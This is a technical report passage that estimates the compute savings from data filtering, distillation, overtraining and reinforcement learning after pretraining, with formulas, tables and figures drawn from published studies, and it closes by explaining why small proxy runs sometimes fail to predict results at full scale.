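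They also found that a filter's benefit depends on what it removes. When training models with 4.2 billion parameters on 84 billion tokens, they kept the quarter of the text that a model trained on Wikipedia predicted best. This improved benchmark scores even though the text was repeated for almost two epochs. Removing passages that overlapped with others left enough text for only a quarter of the run, and training on it for four epochs gave no improvement. Filtering helped more on a noisier dataset.

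Changing the architecture can also help. In their work on model growth, Chen and colleagues trained some transformers that passed text through the same layers several times, which adds computation without adding parameters. With 100 million training tokens repeated for ten epochs, the best number of passes rose from about one at the smallest compute budget to about seven at the largest. Adding passes matched the best result from enlarging the model while using 2.2 times less compute. Extra passes avoid adding parameters, which make it easier for a model to memorize repeated text.

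Synthetic data, meaning text that a model writes, could relieve the shortage more directly, including when a stronger model writes it for a weaker one. Mohri and colleagues did not test synthetic data, but they expect it to move the crossover to higher compute if low-quality pages help by providing useful information. If such pages help mainly by preventing memorization, synthetic data might be better at any scale.

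### Data gains compared with model gains

The contribution of filtering and other data work to past progress depends on the scale at which researchers measure it. In an experiment published in September 2026, researchers chose one public model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The datasets ran from OpenWebText, which has about 9 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit, to the heavily filtered UltraFineWeb. The researchers trained models on combinations of recipe and dataset with compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They searched for the best split between model size and data at each budget and fitted a rule for the learning rate.

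At 10¹⁹ FLOP, replacing the 2019 dataset with the 2025 one gave a multiplier of 12.0, and replacing the model recipe gave 3.7. The product of these figures is 44, but the researchers estimate that changing both together gives 1.57 per year, or about 15 over six years. Multiplying the separate gains therefore overstates the total, as it does for changes to the transformer. The researchers describe the gains as mostly independent because adding a data effect to a model effect explains 88 percent of the variation in benchmark scores, but this doesn't show that the gains multiply in compute.

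The researchers expect data gains to matter less for large models, for the same reasons as Mohri and colleagues. Larger models have the capacity to learn from poor text, and frontier developers train on so much text that strict filtering would force them to repeat what remained many times. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP uses about 6 billion tokens, fewer than even the 2019 dataset contains. The experiment therefore measured the benefit of better text with almost none of the harm from repetition. Runs this small would also barely show the value of some model improvements, which were designed to keep large runs stable or to handle long texts.

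The choice of benchmark also affects the result. Losses can't be compared fairly between models trained on different datasets, because the models have no training text in common, so the researchers used OLMES, a set of ten relatively easy benchmarks made up mostly of multiple-choice questions in English. Filters that select explanatory English prose are well suited to such questions. The Pile, a varied dataset that includes scientific papers, code and legal opinions, did much worse than the older OpenWebText, but it might have done better on a test of programming or legal knowledge. The benchmark also affected the ranking of model recipes. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the GPT-NeoX recipe scored below the GPT-2 recipe, although it had a lower loss on held-out educational text.

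The result is therefore good evidence that data work saved a lot of compute in small runs, as measured on general question answering, but it does not establish that data contributed three times as much as model design in frontier runs.

### Whether better data can raise the exponent

If better data raised the scaling exponent, its savings could grow with compute, at least until the text ran out. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) showed that this is possible in principle by analysing a perceptron, a very simple network that learns to separate two groups of examples. With randomly chosen examples, the perceptron's error falls in inverse proportion to their number, because most new examples add little to what it has already learned. Examples close to the boundary between the groups are harder and more informative.

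Keeping only the hardest examples, always as the same fraction of the collection, helps at first, but the error then goes back to falling with the original exponent. If the developer instead keeps a smaller fraction as the collection grows, the error can fall exponentially with the number of examples kept, which is faster than any power law. Sorscher and colleagues also found that error fell faster than a power law in image classifiers trained on three standard datasets.

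Sorscher and colleagues' advice to filter more strictly is compatible with Goyal and colleagues' findings because the two studies vary different things. Sorscher and colleagues let the pool of available examples grow, so a stricter filter still leaves plenty of data. Goyal and colleagues hold the pool fixed and increase the amount of training. The best filter therefore depends on how much compute a developer has relative to the available data. A small test run will make too strict a filter look best unless it repeats text as much as the planned large run.

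Exponential improvement also requires a very accurate ranking of examples. In the perceptron, if the ranking is even modestly wrong, stricter filtering stops helping once the share of data kept falls below a limit, such as 24 percent, and the power law returns. On ImageNet, most published rankings worked poorly, and the best allowed Sorscher and colleagues to discard only about 20 percent of the images without losing accuracy. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that methods that score each example separately cannot beat the power law when they keep 30 percent of the data or less.

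For language models, the closest test is by Chen and colleagues, who trained a standard transformer and a grown model on both FineWeb, a large web dataset, and FineWeb-Edu, a selection of its educational pages. On FineWeb-Edu, the exponent was 0.1095 for the standard transformer and 0.1146 for the grown model, both about 2 percent lower than on FineWeb, but benchmark scores were higher. Based on the fitted curves for the grown model, matching the scores of various sizes of GPT-3 takes 1.5 to 1.6 times as much compute on FineWeb as on FineWeb-Edu, so the gain is nearly constant across those sizes.

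This comparison has limits. Each exponent describes how well a model predicts text from its own dataset, with a separately fitted irreducible loss, so a 2 percent difference means little. The multiplier of 1.5 to 1.6 relies on extrapolated benchmark curves. The models also saw each page only once, so the experiment could not show the gain shrinking as pages are repeated.

In theory, the choice of data could change the exponent. Cagnetta and colleagues derive the exponent from how quickly correlations between words fade with distance, so a filter that favoured long, coherent documents might alter it. Goyal and colleagues fit different exponents to different slices of their data, from 0.18 for the best tenth to 0.10 for the worst of the four tenths they tested. But they required all slices to share the same coefficient, so any difference in quality had to appear in the exponent. For text, the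 evidence so far suggests that filtering gives a roughly constant gain while good data is plentiful and a shrinking gain once a run has to repeat it.

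## Distillation and overtraining in small models

Small language models have improved faster than one would expect from their own training compute. One reason is distillation, in which a small model (the student) learns from the outputs of another, usually larger, model (the teacher). Distillation appears to take little compute partly because the student's training compute excludes the teacher's. Another reason is overtraining, in which a developer trains a small model on far more text than is compute-optimal. This takes extra training compute but reaches a given level of performance with fewer parameters, so the finished model needs less compute to run.

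DistilBERT, a compressed version of Google's language model BERT, is an early example of distillation. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97 percent of BERT's capabilities with 40 percent fewer parameters and 3 percent of the training compute. That is a multiplier of about 33, not counting the compute used to train BERT itself.

### How a student learns from a teacher

In ordinary training, a model sees only the token that came next in the text. If a sentence ends in "mat", the model learns to give "mat" a higher probability, even if "sofa" would have fitted just as well. A teacher supplies a probability for every possible next token, so the student learns about "sofa" from the same example. At each position, the student minimizes

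−Σ p(x)·log q(x)

where p(x) is the teacher's probability for token x, q(x) is the student's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. Ordinary training is the special case where p is 1 for the token that actually came next and 0 for all others.

At Apple, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. They fitted this law:

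L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) · [1 + (L_T/(d₁·L₀))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁·f₁) · (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

L_S is the student's loss on real text and L_T is the teacher's. L₀ is the loss the student would reach by ordinary training on the same number of tokens. N and D are the student's numbers of parameters and training tokens, and the remaining symbols are fitted constants. The teacher's size and training text affect the student only through L_T, so a small teacher trained for a long time is as useful as a large one with the same loss.

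A better teacher lowers the L_T at the start of the formula but raises the two factors after it, because its predictions are harder to imitate. Past some point, a stronger teacher therefore makes a worse student, an effect called the capacity gap. For a student with 198 million parameters and 4 billion training tokens, the published coefficients give a loss of 2.79 after ordinary training, 2.58 with a teacher whose loss is 2.2, and 2.53 with a teacher at 1.9. With a teacher at 1.6, better than any in the experiments, the student's loss rises to 2.61.

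Busbridge and colleagues explain the capacity gap with a simplified mathematical model. A very capable teacher uses part of its limited capacity to represent patterns that the student cannot, which leaves less for the patterns that the student could learn. The gap therefore depends on how well each model learns, which is only partly a matter of size.

*Ministral 3* (2026), a report from the French company Mistral, also finds this effect in pretraining but says stronger teachers still help in later training stages. *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026), however, finds a limit on how strong a useful teacher can be when the student learns from feedback on its own answers.

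### When distillation beats ordinary training

If we ignore the teacher's compute, distillation saves compute up to a certain amount of training, which is higher for larger students. Beyond that point, ordinary training does as well or better. Distillation helps a student approach the lowest loss its size allows, but it doesn't lower that limit. For a student of fixed size, the compute multiplier therefore shrinks as training continues and eventually falls to 1 or below.

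Short of that limit, distillation can save substantial compute. Busbridge and colleagues estimate that distilling a 500-million-parameter student to a loss of 2.4 takes about three quarters of the compute of ordinary training, a multiplier of 1.3. For a 10-billion-parameter student and a target loss of 2.2, it takes about half, a multiplier of 2. They say these figures include the compute used to train the teacher, but this is probably a mislabelling, because they also find that ordinary training is always more efficient when that compute is counted.

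The total cost of distillation has three parts:

C ≈ 6·N_S·D_S + 2·N_T·D_S + 6·N_T·D_T

The subscripts S and T stand for student and teacher. The three terms cover training the student, running the teacher on the student's text, and training the teacher. Running the teacher takes more compute than training the student if the teacher is more than three times the student's size.

Suppose a student with 1 billion parameters needs 200 billion tokens (1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP) to train without a teacher, but 100 billion with one. The teacher has 2 billion parameters and was trained on 200 billion tokens.

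| Costs included | Compute per student (FLOP) | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 6.0 × 10²⁰ | 2.0 |
| Training the student and running the teacher | 1.0 × 10²¹ | 1.2 |
| All costs, with one student | 3.4 × 10²¹ | 0.35 |
| All costs, with the teacher's share divided among ten students | 8.8 × 10²⁰ | 1.4 |

The last row assumes that the developer stores the teacher's probabilities and trains all ten students on the same text. Distillation makes sense when a teacher already exists or will serve several purposes. Training directly is better for a developer who has no teacher and wants only one small model.

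### Costs in practice

The measured saving from distillation depends heavily on which compute is counted, as Nvidia's *Minitron* models show. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024) describes how Nvidia made models with 8 billion and 4 billion parameters from one with 15 billion. It pruned the large model, removing the least important parts, and then used distillation to recover the lost quality. Each smaller model needed 40 times fewer training tokens than it would have needed if trained from scratch. For the whole family, including the 15-billion-parameter model, the compute saving was only a factor of 1.8. For the smallest model alone, counting the compute used to run the large model as a teacher lowers the saving from a factor of 40 to about 18.

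Mistral used a similar method for Ministral 3. It pruned a model with 24 billion parameters to 14 billion, then 8 billion, then 3 billion, with a round of distillation after each step. Mistral trained the resulting models on 1 trillion to 3 trillion tokens, while Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion. Mistral's 8-billion-parameter model scored 79.3 on MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, and Alibaba's model of the same size scored 79.4. On mathematics problems, Mistral's model scored 62.6 to Alibaba's 57.6.

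At 3 trillion tokens, training Mistral's 8-billion-parameter model would take about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, a twelfth of the compute for Alibaba's. Running the 24-billion-parameter teacher on the same text takes the same amount of compute, which reduces the saving to a factor of six. This estimate excludes the compute used to train the teacher and the 14-billion-parameter model from which Mistral made the smaller one.

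Distillation also can't explain all of the students' quality, because the teacher scored 55.8 on the same mathematics test, lower than even the 3-billion-parameter student's 60.1. Some of the improvement probably came from different training text.

*Small LLMs* (2026) offers a more controlled comparison, but only for pruning. A 4-billion-parameter model trained from scratch reached a loss of 3.11 after 10 billion tokens and 2.80 after 30 billion. A model of the same size, pruned from an 8-billion-parameter parent, reached 2.62 and 2.47 after the same amounts of further training. The pruned model had a lower loss after 10 billion tokens than the other had after 30 billion, so it needed less than a third as much further training to match it. But the parent had already trained on 200 billion tokens. Including that training, the pruned model's 10-billion-token run took about 14 times as much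 compute as the 30-billion-token run from scratch.

Distillation can also replace some of the training that follows pretraining. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) says that distilling Alibaba's small models at this stage took a tenth of the GPU hours of the four-stage process used for its largest ones. The teachers had to go through that process first. *Confucius3-Math* (2025) adds that if the teacher must respond to the student's answers during training, a developer using DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher would need at least one extra server just to run it.

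### Why the largest model is different

A developer training the largest model so far has no larger teacher to learn from. Epoch AI notes that if nobody has trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation can reproduce existing capabilities with less compute, but it doesn't make a new 10²⁵ FLOP model more capable than the current best.

A company's best released model is sometimes smaller than the largest one it has trained. Epoch AI thinks it's possible that OpenAI distilled its reasoning model o3 partly from the larger GPT-4.5. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) found that weaker teachers can also improve stronger students, and that a teacher with 3.8 billion parameters could give better results than one with 8 billion. The experiments used at most 300 billion training tokens, so they don't show whether a weaker teacher would help a frontier run.

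Busbridge and colleagues also saw students outperform weaker teachers, but only with limited training. A student that learns only from a teacher's probabilities eventually copies the teacher's mistakes, and its loss rises back towards the teacher's. To benefit from a weak teacher in a very long run, a developer would probably have to combine distillation with ordinary training or stop distilling partway through.

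### What overtraining costs

Overtraining needs no teacher. Meta trained Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens, or 1,875 tokens per parameter. The loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues gives an estimate of what this cost:

1. Training took 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP.
2. The predicted loss is 0.175 from limited size, plus 0.084 from limited text, plus the irreducible 1.69, which makes 1.949.
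3. A compute-optimal model with the same loss would have about 26 billion parameters and train on about 2.3 trillion tokens.
4. Training that model would take about 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP.

The smaller model has less than a third of the parameters but needs twice the training compute, so the compute multiplier of overtraining is 0.5. The multiplier falls further if the developer keeps the model at 8 billion parameters and adds more text:

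| Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters of the compute-optimal equivalent | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²² | 10 billion | 0.98 |
| 5 trillion | 2.4 × 10²³ | 19 billion | 0.73 |
| 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 26 billion | 0.50 |
| 100 trillion | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 40 billion | 0.19 |

These multipliers depend heavily on the formula's constants. With the values that Besiroglu and colleagues re-estimated, the equivalent of the 15-trillion-token model has about 34 billion parameters and needs 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, so the multiplier is 0.18. The re-estimated constants lower the best ratio at this scale from about 88 tokens per parameter to about 19, so training on 1,875 tokens per parameter is much further from the optimum.

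If a developer instead keeps the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed as models grow, the cost of overtraining stays about the same at every scale. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters on three web datasets. For ratios from 20 to 640 tokens per parameter, the scaling lines were nearly parallel. They describe the lines with

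L = E + (a·M^η + b·M^(−η))·C^(−η)

where M is the number of tokens per parameter and η is the scaling exponent. From this formula, a model trained on m times the best ratio needs

[(m^η + m^(−η))/2]^(1/η)

times as much compute to reach the same loss. With an exponent of 0.154, that is 1.5 times as much compute for m = 10, 2.4 times for m = 32 and 4.5 times for m = 100. C does not appear in the expression, so overtraining at a fixed ratio is a constant loss in compute efficiency.

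Gadre and colleagues also showed that developers can predict the results of overtraining from small runs. They predicted the loss of a model with 1.4 billion parameters and 900 billion training tokens to within 0.7 percent, using 300 times less compute than it took to train the model. An error of that size corresponds to roughly 20 percent of the compute on Hoffmann and colleagues' curve. Gadre and colleagues could also predict average scores over 17 tasks, but their predictions for single tasks were often far off.

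### When a smaller model pays for itself

Overtraining makes sense when people will use the model heavily. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, so the 8-billion-parameter model saves about 3.6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token compared with its 26-billion-parameter equivalent. It makes up for its extra training compute after about 10 trillion tokens of use. With the re-estimated constants, the equivalent model takes less compute to train but is also larger, so the 8-billion-parameter model saves more per token and the break-even point rises only to about 11 trillion tokens.

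Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, turn this into a general rule. For a target loss, they choose the model size and amount of training text that minimize the total

6·N·D_training + 2·N·D_use

A developer might want the quality of a compute-optimal model with 30 billion parameters and expect to process 10 trillion tokens with it. Training a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times as much text would cut total compute by 28 percent. The developer has to estimate demand before training starts, and a poor estimate would lead them to choose the wrong model size.

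They also trained 47 models with between 150 million and 6 billion parameters to test how long overtraining keeps reducing the loss. The loss was still falling at 10,000 tokens per parameter in the smallest model, and at up to 1,000 in larger ones. But scaling laws fitted only to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter overestimated how much the additional text would reduce the loss. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their constants mostly to such runs, so the 8-billion-parameter model may match a compute-optimal model somewhat smaller than the formula predicts.

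Repeated sampling, in which a model makes several attempts at a problem, strengthens the case for small models because a smaller model can make more attempts with the same compute. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) optimized model size, amount of training text and number of attempts together under one total compute budget. On eight tasks, the best choice was a model trained on far more text than scaling studies usually cover. The paper confirmed this by training such models, and their advantage remained after post-training.

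### Whether overtrained models are harder to fine-tune

As with Muon and AdamW, a model with lower loss after pretraining can do worse after fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, saved at different points in pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. But after fine-tuning to follow instructions, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3 percent worse than the version trained on 2.3 trillion, and about as well as the version trained on 1.5 trillion.

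Their explanation is that long training makes a model more sensitive to changes in its parameters. They tested this by pretraining models with 15 million to 90 million parameters on different amounts of text, then adding random noise of a fixed size to the parameters. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise harmed it, and fine-tuning had a similar effect. At some point, the added sensitivity outweighs the benefit of further pretraining.

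Springer and colleagues did not see the decline in 7-billion-parameter models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, which is about 430 tokens per parameter. In OLMo-1B, the decline began at around 2,500 tokens per parameter. A 7-billion-parameter model would need about 17.5 trillion tokens to reach that ratio, so larger models might also decline if trained for long enough.

Newer work suggests that the problem depends partly on pretraining settings. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, found that lowering the learning rate during pretraining makes the model's loss more sensitive to small parameter changes, and that the model then forgets more during fine-tuning. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that stronger weight decay during pretraining makes models easier to fine-tune, and that the value with the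 best pretraining loss doesn't always give the best fine-tuned model. Developers may therefore be able to delay the decline by choosing pretraining settings based on how well the model performs after fine-tuning.

### What trends in small models measure

A common way to show progress is to track the smallest model that reaches a given score. Alibaba's Qwen3 base models with 8, 4 and 1.7 billion parameters beat the previous generation's models with 14, 7 and 3 billion on more than half of the benchmarks, a clear improvement by this measure. But Alibaba also trained Qwen3 on about twice as many tokens. Training a model with half the parameters on twice the tokens takes about the same compute, so the smaller models did not save training compute.

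Using model size as a proxy for training compute can produce a large error. Suppose the smallest model that reaches some score shrinks from 26 billion parameters to 8 billion, entirely because of overtraining. An analyst who assumes both models are compute-optimal would use the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues to estimate their training compute at 3.6 × 10²³ and 2.6 × 10²² FLOP. The analyst would then report a 14-fold saving, even though training compute would actually have doubled.

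Using each model's actual training compute fixes this error but not the one from distillation. Epoch AI compares GPT-3 with OpenAI's much newer gpt-oss-20b, which used about the same training compute and scores far higher on the MMLU knowledge test. The comparison implies that the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of 2 to 5 per year. If OpenAI used larger models to write or select training text for gpt-oss-20b, part of that gain came from compute that the comparison leaves out.

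The size of the smallest model that reaches a given score reflects better architectures and training text, but also longer training and help from larger models. Longer training lowers the compute multiplier. Help from a larger model raises it only if the larger model's training compute is left out of the count or split among several models. A decline in the smallest model's size is good evidence that a given capability is becoming cheaper to run. It does not give the multiplier for a frontier run, where developers must pay for all the training compute and usually have no stronger model to learn from.

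## Reinforcement learning after pretraining

A developer without a stronger model to use as a teacher can still train a model on its own attempts at problems. In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, the model attempts problems such as mathematics questions or programming exercises, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip) for this stage of R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, equal to 3.75 percent of its pretraining compute. The paper also notes that reinforcement learning compute grew more than tenfold between OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3.

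### The success-rate threshold

A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), works as follows:

1. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, often 16.
2. A program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward. If 2 of 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.125, so each success gets 0.875 and each failure gets −0.125.
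4. Training raises the probability of the attempts with positive values and lowers the probability of those with negative values.

If all 16 attempts fail, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Suppose one model solves each problem with a probability of 0.01 percent and another with a probability of 10 percent. Both make 16 attempts at each of 48 problems before every update:

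| | Success rate of 0.01% | Success rate of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of attempts per success | 10,000 | 10 |
| Chance of at least one success in 16 attempts | 0.16% | 81% |
| Problems with at least one success, out of 48 | 0.08 | 39 |

The weaker model gets one useful problem about every 13 updates, while the stronger one gets 39 per update, or about 500 times as many. If the stronger model is ten times larger, each of its attempts takes about ten times the compute, but it still gets about 50 times as many useful problems for the same compute.

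The threshold is gradual because a developer can run more attempts. With 10,000 attempts per problem, the weaker model would have a 63 percent chance of at least one success, but this would take 625 times the compute of 16 attempts. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in which the model failed every attempt at a task far beyond its ability, and its reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps.

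Adding easier problems can help a model start learning a task that is too hard for it. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied a graph search task that their model never solved at first. Methods that reward partial progress, encourage varied attempts or assign credit to individual steps all failed. Adding easier versions of the task to the training set worked, with no change to the algorithm. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) found that rewarding a particular answer format in addition to correctness can hold back models that struggle to follow the format at first.

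Below the threshold, reinforcement learning uses compute but barely improves the model, so its compute multiplier is slightly below 1, even if the same method would save a lot of compute with a stronger model.

### Ceilings and speed

Above the threshold, performance rises and eventually levels off. Khatri and colleagues describe this with an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the pass rate, the average share of attempts that succeed, and R₀ is its starting value. C is the compute used for reinforcement learning. A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. A change to the method can raise the ceiling, or it can change C_mid or B so that the model approaches the same ceiling with less compute.

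Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare such changes, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters learning mathematics. They measured the pass rate on 1,000 problems held out of training. Calculating the model's final layer with higher numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Changing how the algorithm rescales rewards made little difference to the ceiling.

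The effect of a change can depend on the rest of the recipe. Khatri and colleagues combined their best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then reversed one choice at a time. Almost every version, including the one with lower precision, reached a similar ceiling, and they differed mainly in speed. Small differences in the ceiling are uncertain because it varied by up to about 0.02 between repeated runs of the same recipe.

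A training method that is ahead early can still reach a lower final pass rate. When Khatri and colleagues raised the limit on the length of each attempt from about 14,000 tokens to 32,000, the model improved more slowly but reached a higher final pass rate. Longer attempts take more compute, so the model makes fewer of them per GPU-hour, but they probably let it solve problems that need more reasoning than the shorter limit allows. Larger batches similarly slowed improvement but raised the final pass rate.

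The fitted values show what this does to the multiplier. They are A = 0.610, B = 1.92 and C_mid = 2,542 GPU-hours for the shorter limit, and 0.645, 1.89 and 11,272 for the longer one. Solving the curve for compute gives

C = C_mid · [(R − R₀)/(A − R)]^(1/B)

If both runs start from a pass rate of 0.30, this gives:

| Target pass rate | GPU-hours with shorter limit | GPU-hours with longer limit | Multiplier of the longer limit |
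|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 3,500 | 13,400 | 0.26 |
| 0.600 | 14,900 | 30,800 | 0.49 |
| 0.609 | 50,000 | 35,000 | 1.4 |
| 0.620 | Never reaches it | 43,000 | Undefined |

Assuming a starting pass rate of 0.20 or 0.40 barely changes the multipliers. The longer limit looks nearly four times worse at a pass rate of 0.5, but only it reaches 0.62. Between those points, the multiplier grows without bound as the target approaches the lower of the two ceilings. A single multiplier is therefore even less informative here than for two pretraining methods whose losses approach the same floor. The exact crossover is uncertain because the ceilings differ by only 0.035.

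### How well early curves predict longer runs

Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their largest run and extended it to 100,000. The actual results followed the curve closely and levelled off near a pass rate of 0.65. A power law fitted to the same early data wrongly predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem. For Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model from Meta, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours also predicted the results up to 45,000.

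These forecasts are good, but they cover only a two- to threefold increase in compute, compared with an eightfold increase in Chen and colleagues' test of model growth. The forecasts also require stable training. A recipe modelled on DeepSeek's broke down after about 6,000 GPU-hours because too many attempts ran past the length limit.

In an independent test, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, 2026) show that a short run may not reveal the ceiling. They trained a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters for 200 steps, once on mathematics alone and once on mathematics and code. They fitted an S-shaped curve and a straight line to the results against the logarithm of compute, then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The two fits were often almost indistinguishable over the first 200 steps. After that, the mathematics run stayed closer to the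 straight line, which has no ceiling, while the mixed run levelled off. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics but less so for coding and planning.

### Comparisons across model sizes

Larger models generally gain more from the same amount of reinforcement learning. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems. Within each size, the share of test problems the model got wrong fell roughly as a power of compute:

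log L = −k(N)·log C + E(N)

k(N) = K_max/(1 + N₀/N)

Here L is the share of wrong answers, N is the number of parameters, and E(N) sets the height of the line. The exponent k rises with model size toward a limit, K_max, and its growth slowed noticeably above 32 billion parameters. At equal compute, the 32-billion-parameter model outperformed the 72-billion-parameter model early in training because it could complete more steps. The same formula fitted Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, although the largest reached only about 50 percent accuracy, compared with 59 percent for the largest Qwen model.

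In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, Scout had an estimated ceiling of 0.71 and passed the 8-billion-parameter model's final performance with a sixth of that model's reinforcement learning compute. But the factor of six does not apply to training as a whole, because neither study includes pretraining compute in these comparisons, and the larger models had used far more of it.

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) counted the compute of both stages. They trained small language models on records of human chess games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning about moves, and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. The main comparison covered 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, with models of 20 million to 680 million parameters.

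Models with a lower pretraining loss solved more puzzles after the same amount of reinforcement learning, and models pretrained on more text gained more from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. For the 20-million-parameter model, the optimal share of total compute for reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 32 percent as the compute budget grew.

Some of that rise could come from keeping the model small, since extra pretraining helps a small model less and less. But the best share also rose when Shen and colleagues used their fitted law to choose the model size for each budget. It was about 20 percent at the budget where the best size was 50 million parameters, and 28 percent where the best size was 680 million. They found the same two effects of pretraining in a 1-billion-parameter language model that they trained on up to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text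 and then on mathematics problems.

This is the most direct evidence that reinforcement learning helps more as the scale of pretraining grows, but it comes from models far smaller than frontier ones. The trend also weakened on easy puzzles, where strong models had little room to improve.

### Distillation or reinforcement learning for small models

Distillation can help a small model past the success-rate threshold, because the teacher supplies solutions that the student would rarely find itself. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek compared distillation with reinforcement learning on the same Qwen base model with 32 billion parameters. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the model scored 47.0 percent after reinforcement learning and 72.6 percent after distillation from DeepSeek-R1. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists a score of 71.0 percent for DeepSeek's much larger V3 base model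 after reinforcement learning. These are final scores, so some of the gap between the two base models may have existed before reinforcement learning.

Mistral found a smaller advantage for distillation in a 24-billion-parameter model. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) reports that the model's average benchmark score was 60.7 with distillation and 58.9 with reinforcement learning. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that reinforcement learning did better than distillation in almost all the small models tested when both methods used the same questions, and that distillation followed by reinforcement learning did best.

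Small models therefore don't always gain more from distillation. The result probably depends on how strong the teacher is and how often the student already succeeds. Distillation can also harm other skills. When Cheng and colleagues trained a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on a Qwen model's mathematical solutions, the Gemma model's scores fell on every test outside mathematics. None of these comparisons gives a compute multiplier that includes the cost of the teacher.

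### No function from compute to multiplier

No public study gives a precise formula for how the compute multiplier from reinforcement learning changes with training compute. *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, by Epoch AI, comes closest, but it gives only a single rough estimate. Epoch AI fitted a curve of benchmark scores against pretraining compute for OpenAI's GPT models. It then estimated that GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much pretraining compute to match o1, its likely successor with reasoning training, on a set of difficult science questions. Across several benchmarks and pairs of models, the central estimate was about 10 times, with a range from 1 to 100.

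That figure also includes the benefit of longer thinking when the model answers a question. Based on data from versions of Anthropic's Claude, Epoch AI estimates that training and longer thinking contribute about equally. Since their effects multiply, a total factor of 10 would mean about 3 from each. The estimate is also uncertain because Epoch AI had to guess which base model each reasoning model came from.

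The multiplier also depends on how many attempts the test allows. Cheng and colleagues often found that reinforcement learning raised the success rate on a single attempt but lowered the share of problems the model could solve within 1,024 attempts. In those cases, the multiplier would be above 1 for one attempt and below 1 for 1,024. But on a planning task that the base model rarely solved, reinforcement learning raised the success rate from 3.8 to 9.9 percent for one attempt and from 34 to 51 percent for 1,024.

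Measuring directly how the savings from reinforcement learning change with scale would require comparing models with and without it at several levels of total compute. Shen and colleagues have much of the necessary data for chess, but they report puzzle scores and the best division of compute instead of multipliers.

Forethought thinks it rather likely that the gains from reinforcement learning depend strongly on scale, but says the evidence is not conclusive. It says experiments would have to account for many earlier choices about data and pretraining. The main benefit may also lie in tasks unlike those used in training, and Forethought knows of no clear public way to measure that. Results on such tasks can vary widely between models. When Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same mathematics problems, the two models' scores moved in opposite directions on many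 tasks outside mathematics.

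## Testing innovations on scaling ladders and proxy runs

Developers have to choose the architecture, optimizer and data for a frontier run before knowing how they will perform at that scale. Trying every option at full size would cost too much, so developers test them in proxy runs, small training runs that stand in for the large one.

Results from small models don't always hold at larger scales. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's paper on Gopher, reports that Adafactor, an optimizer that needs less memory than Adam, was stable and performed well in small models. At 7.1 billion parameters, its loss began to diverge slightly from Adam's, which had not happened at 1.4 billion. Training remained unstable even with half of Adam's maximum learning rate.

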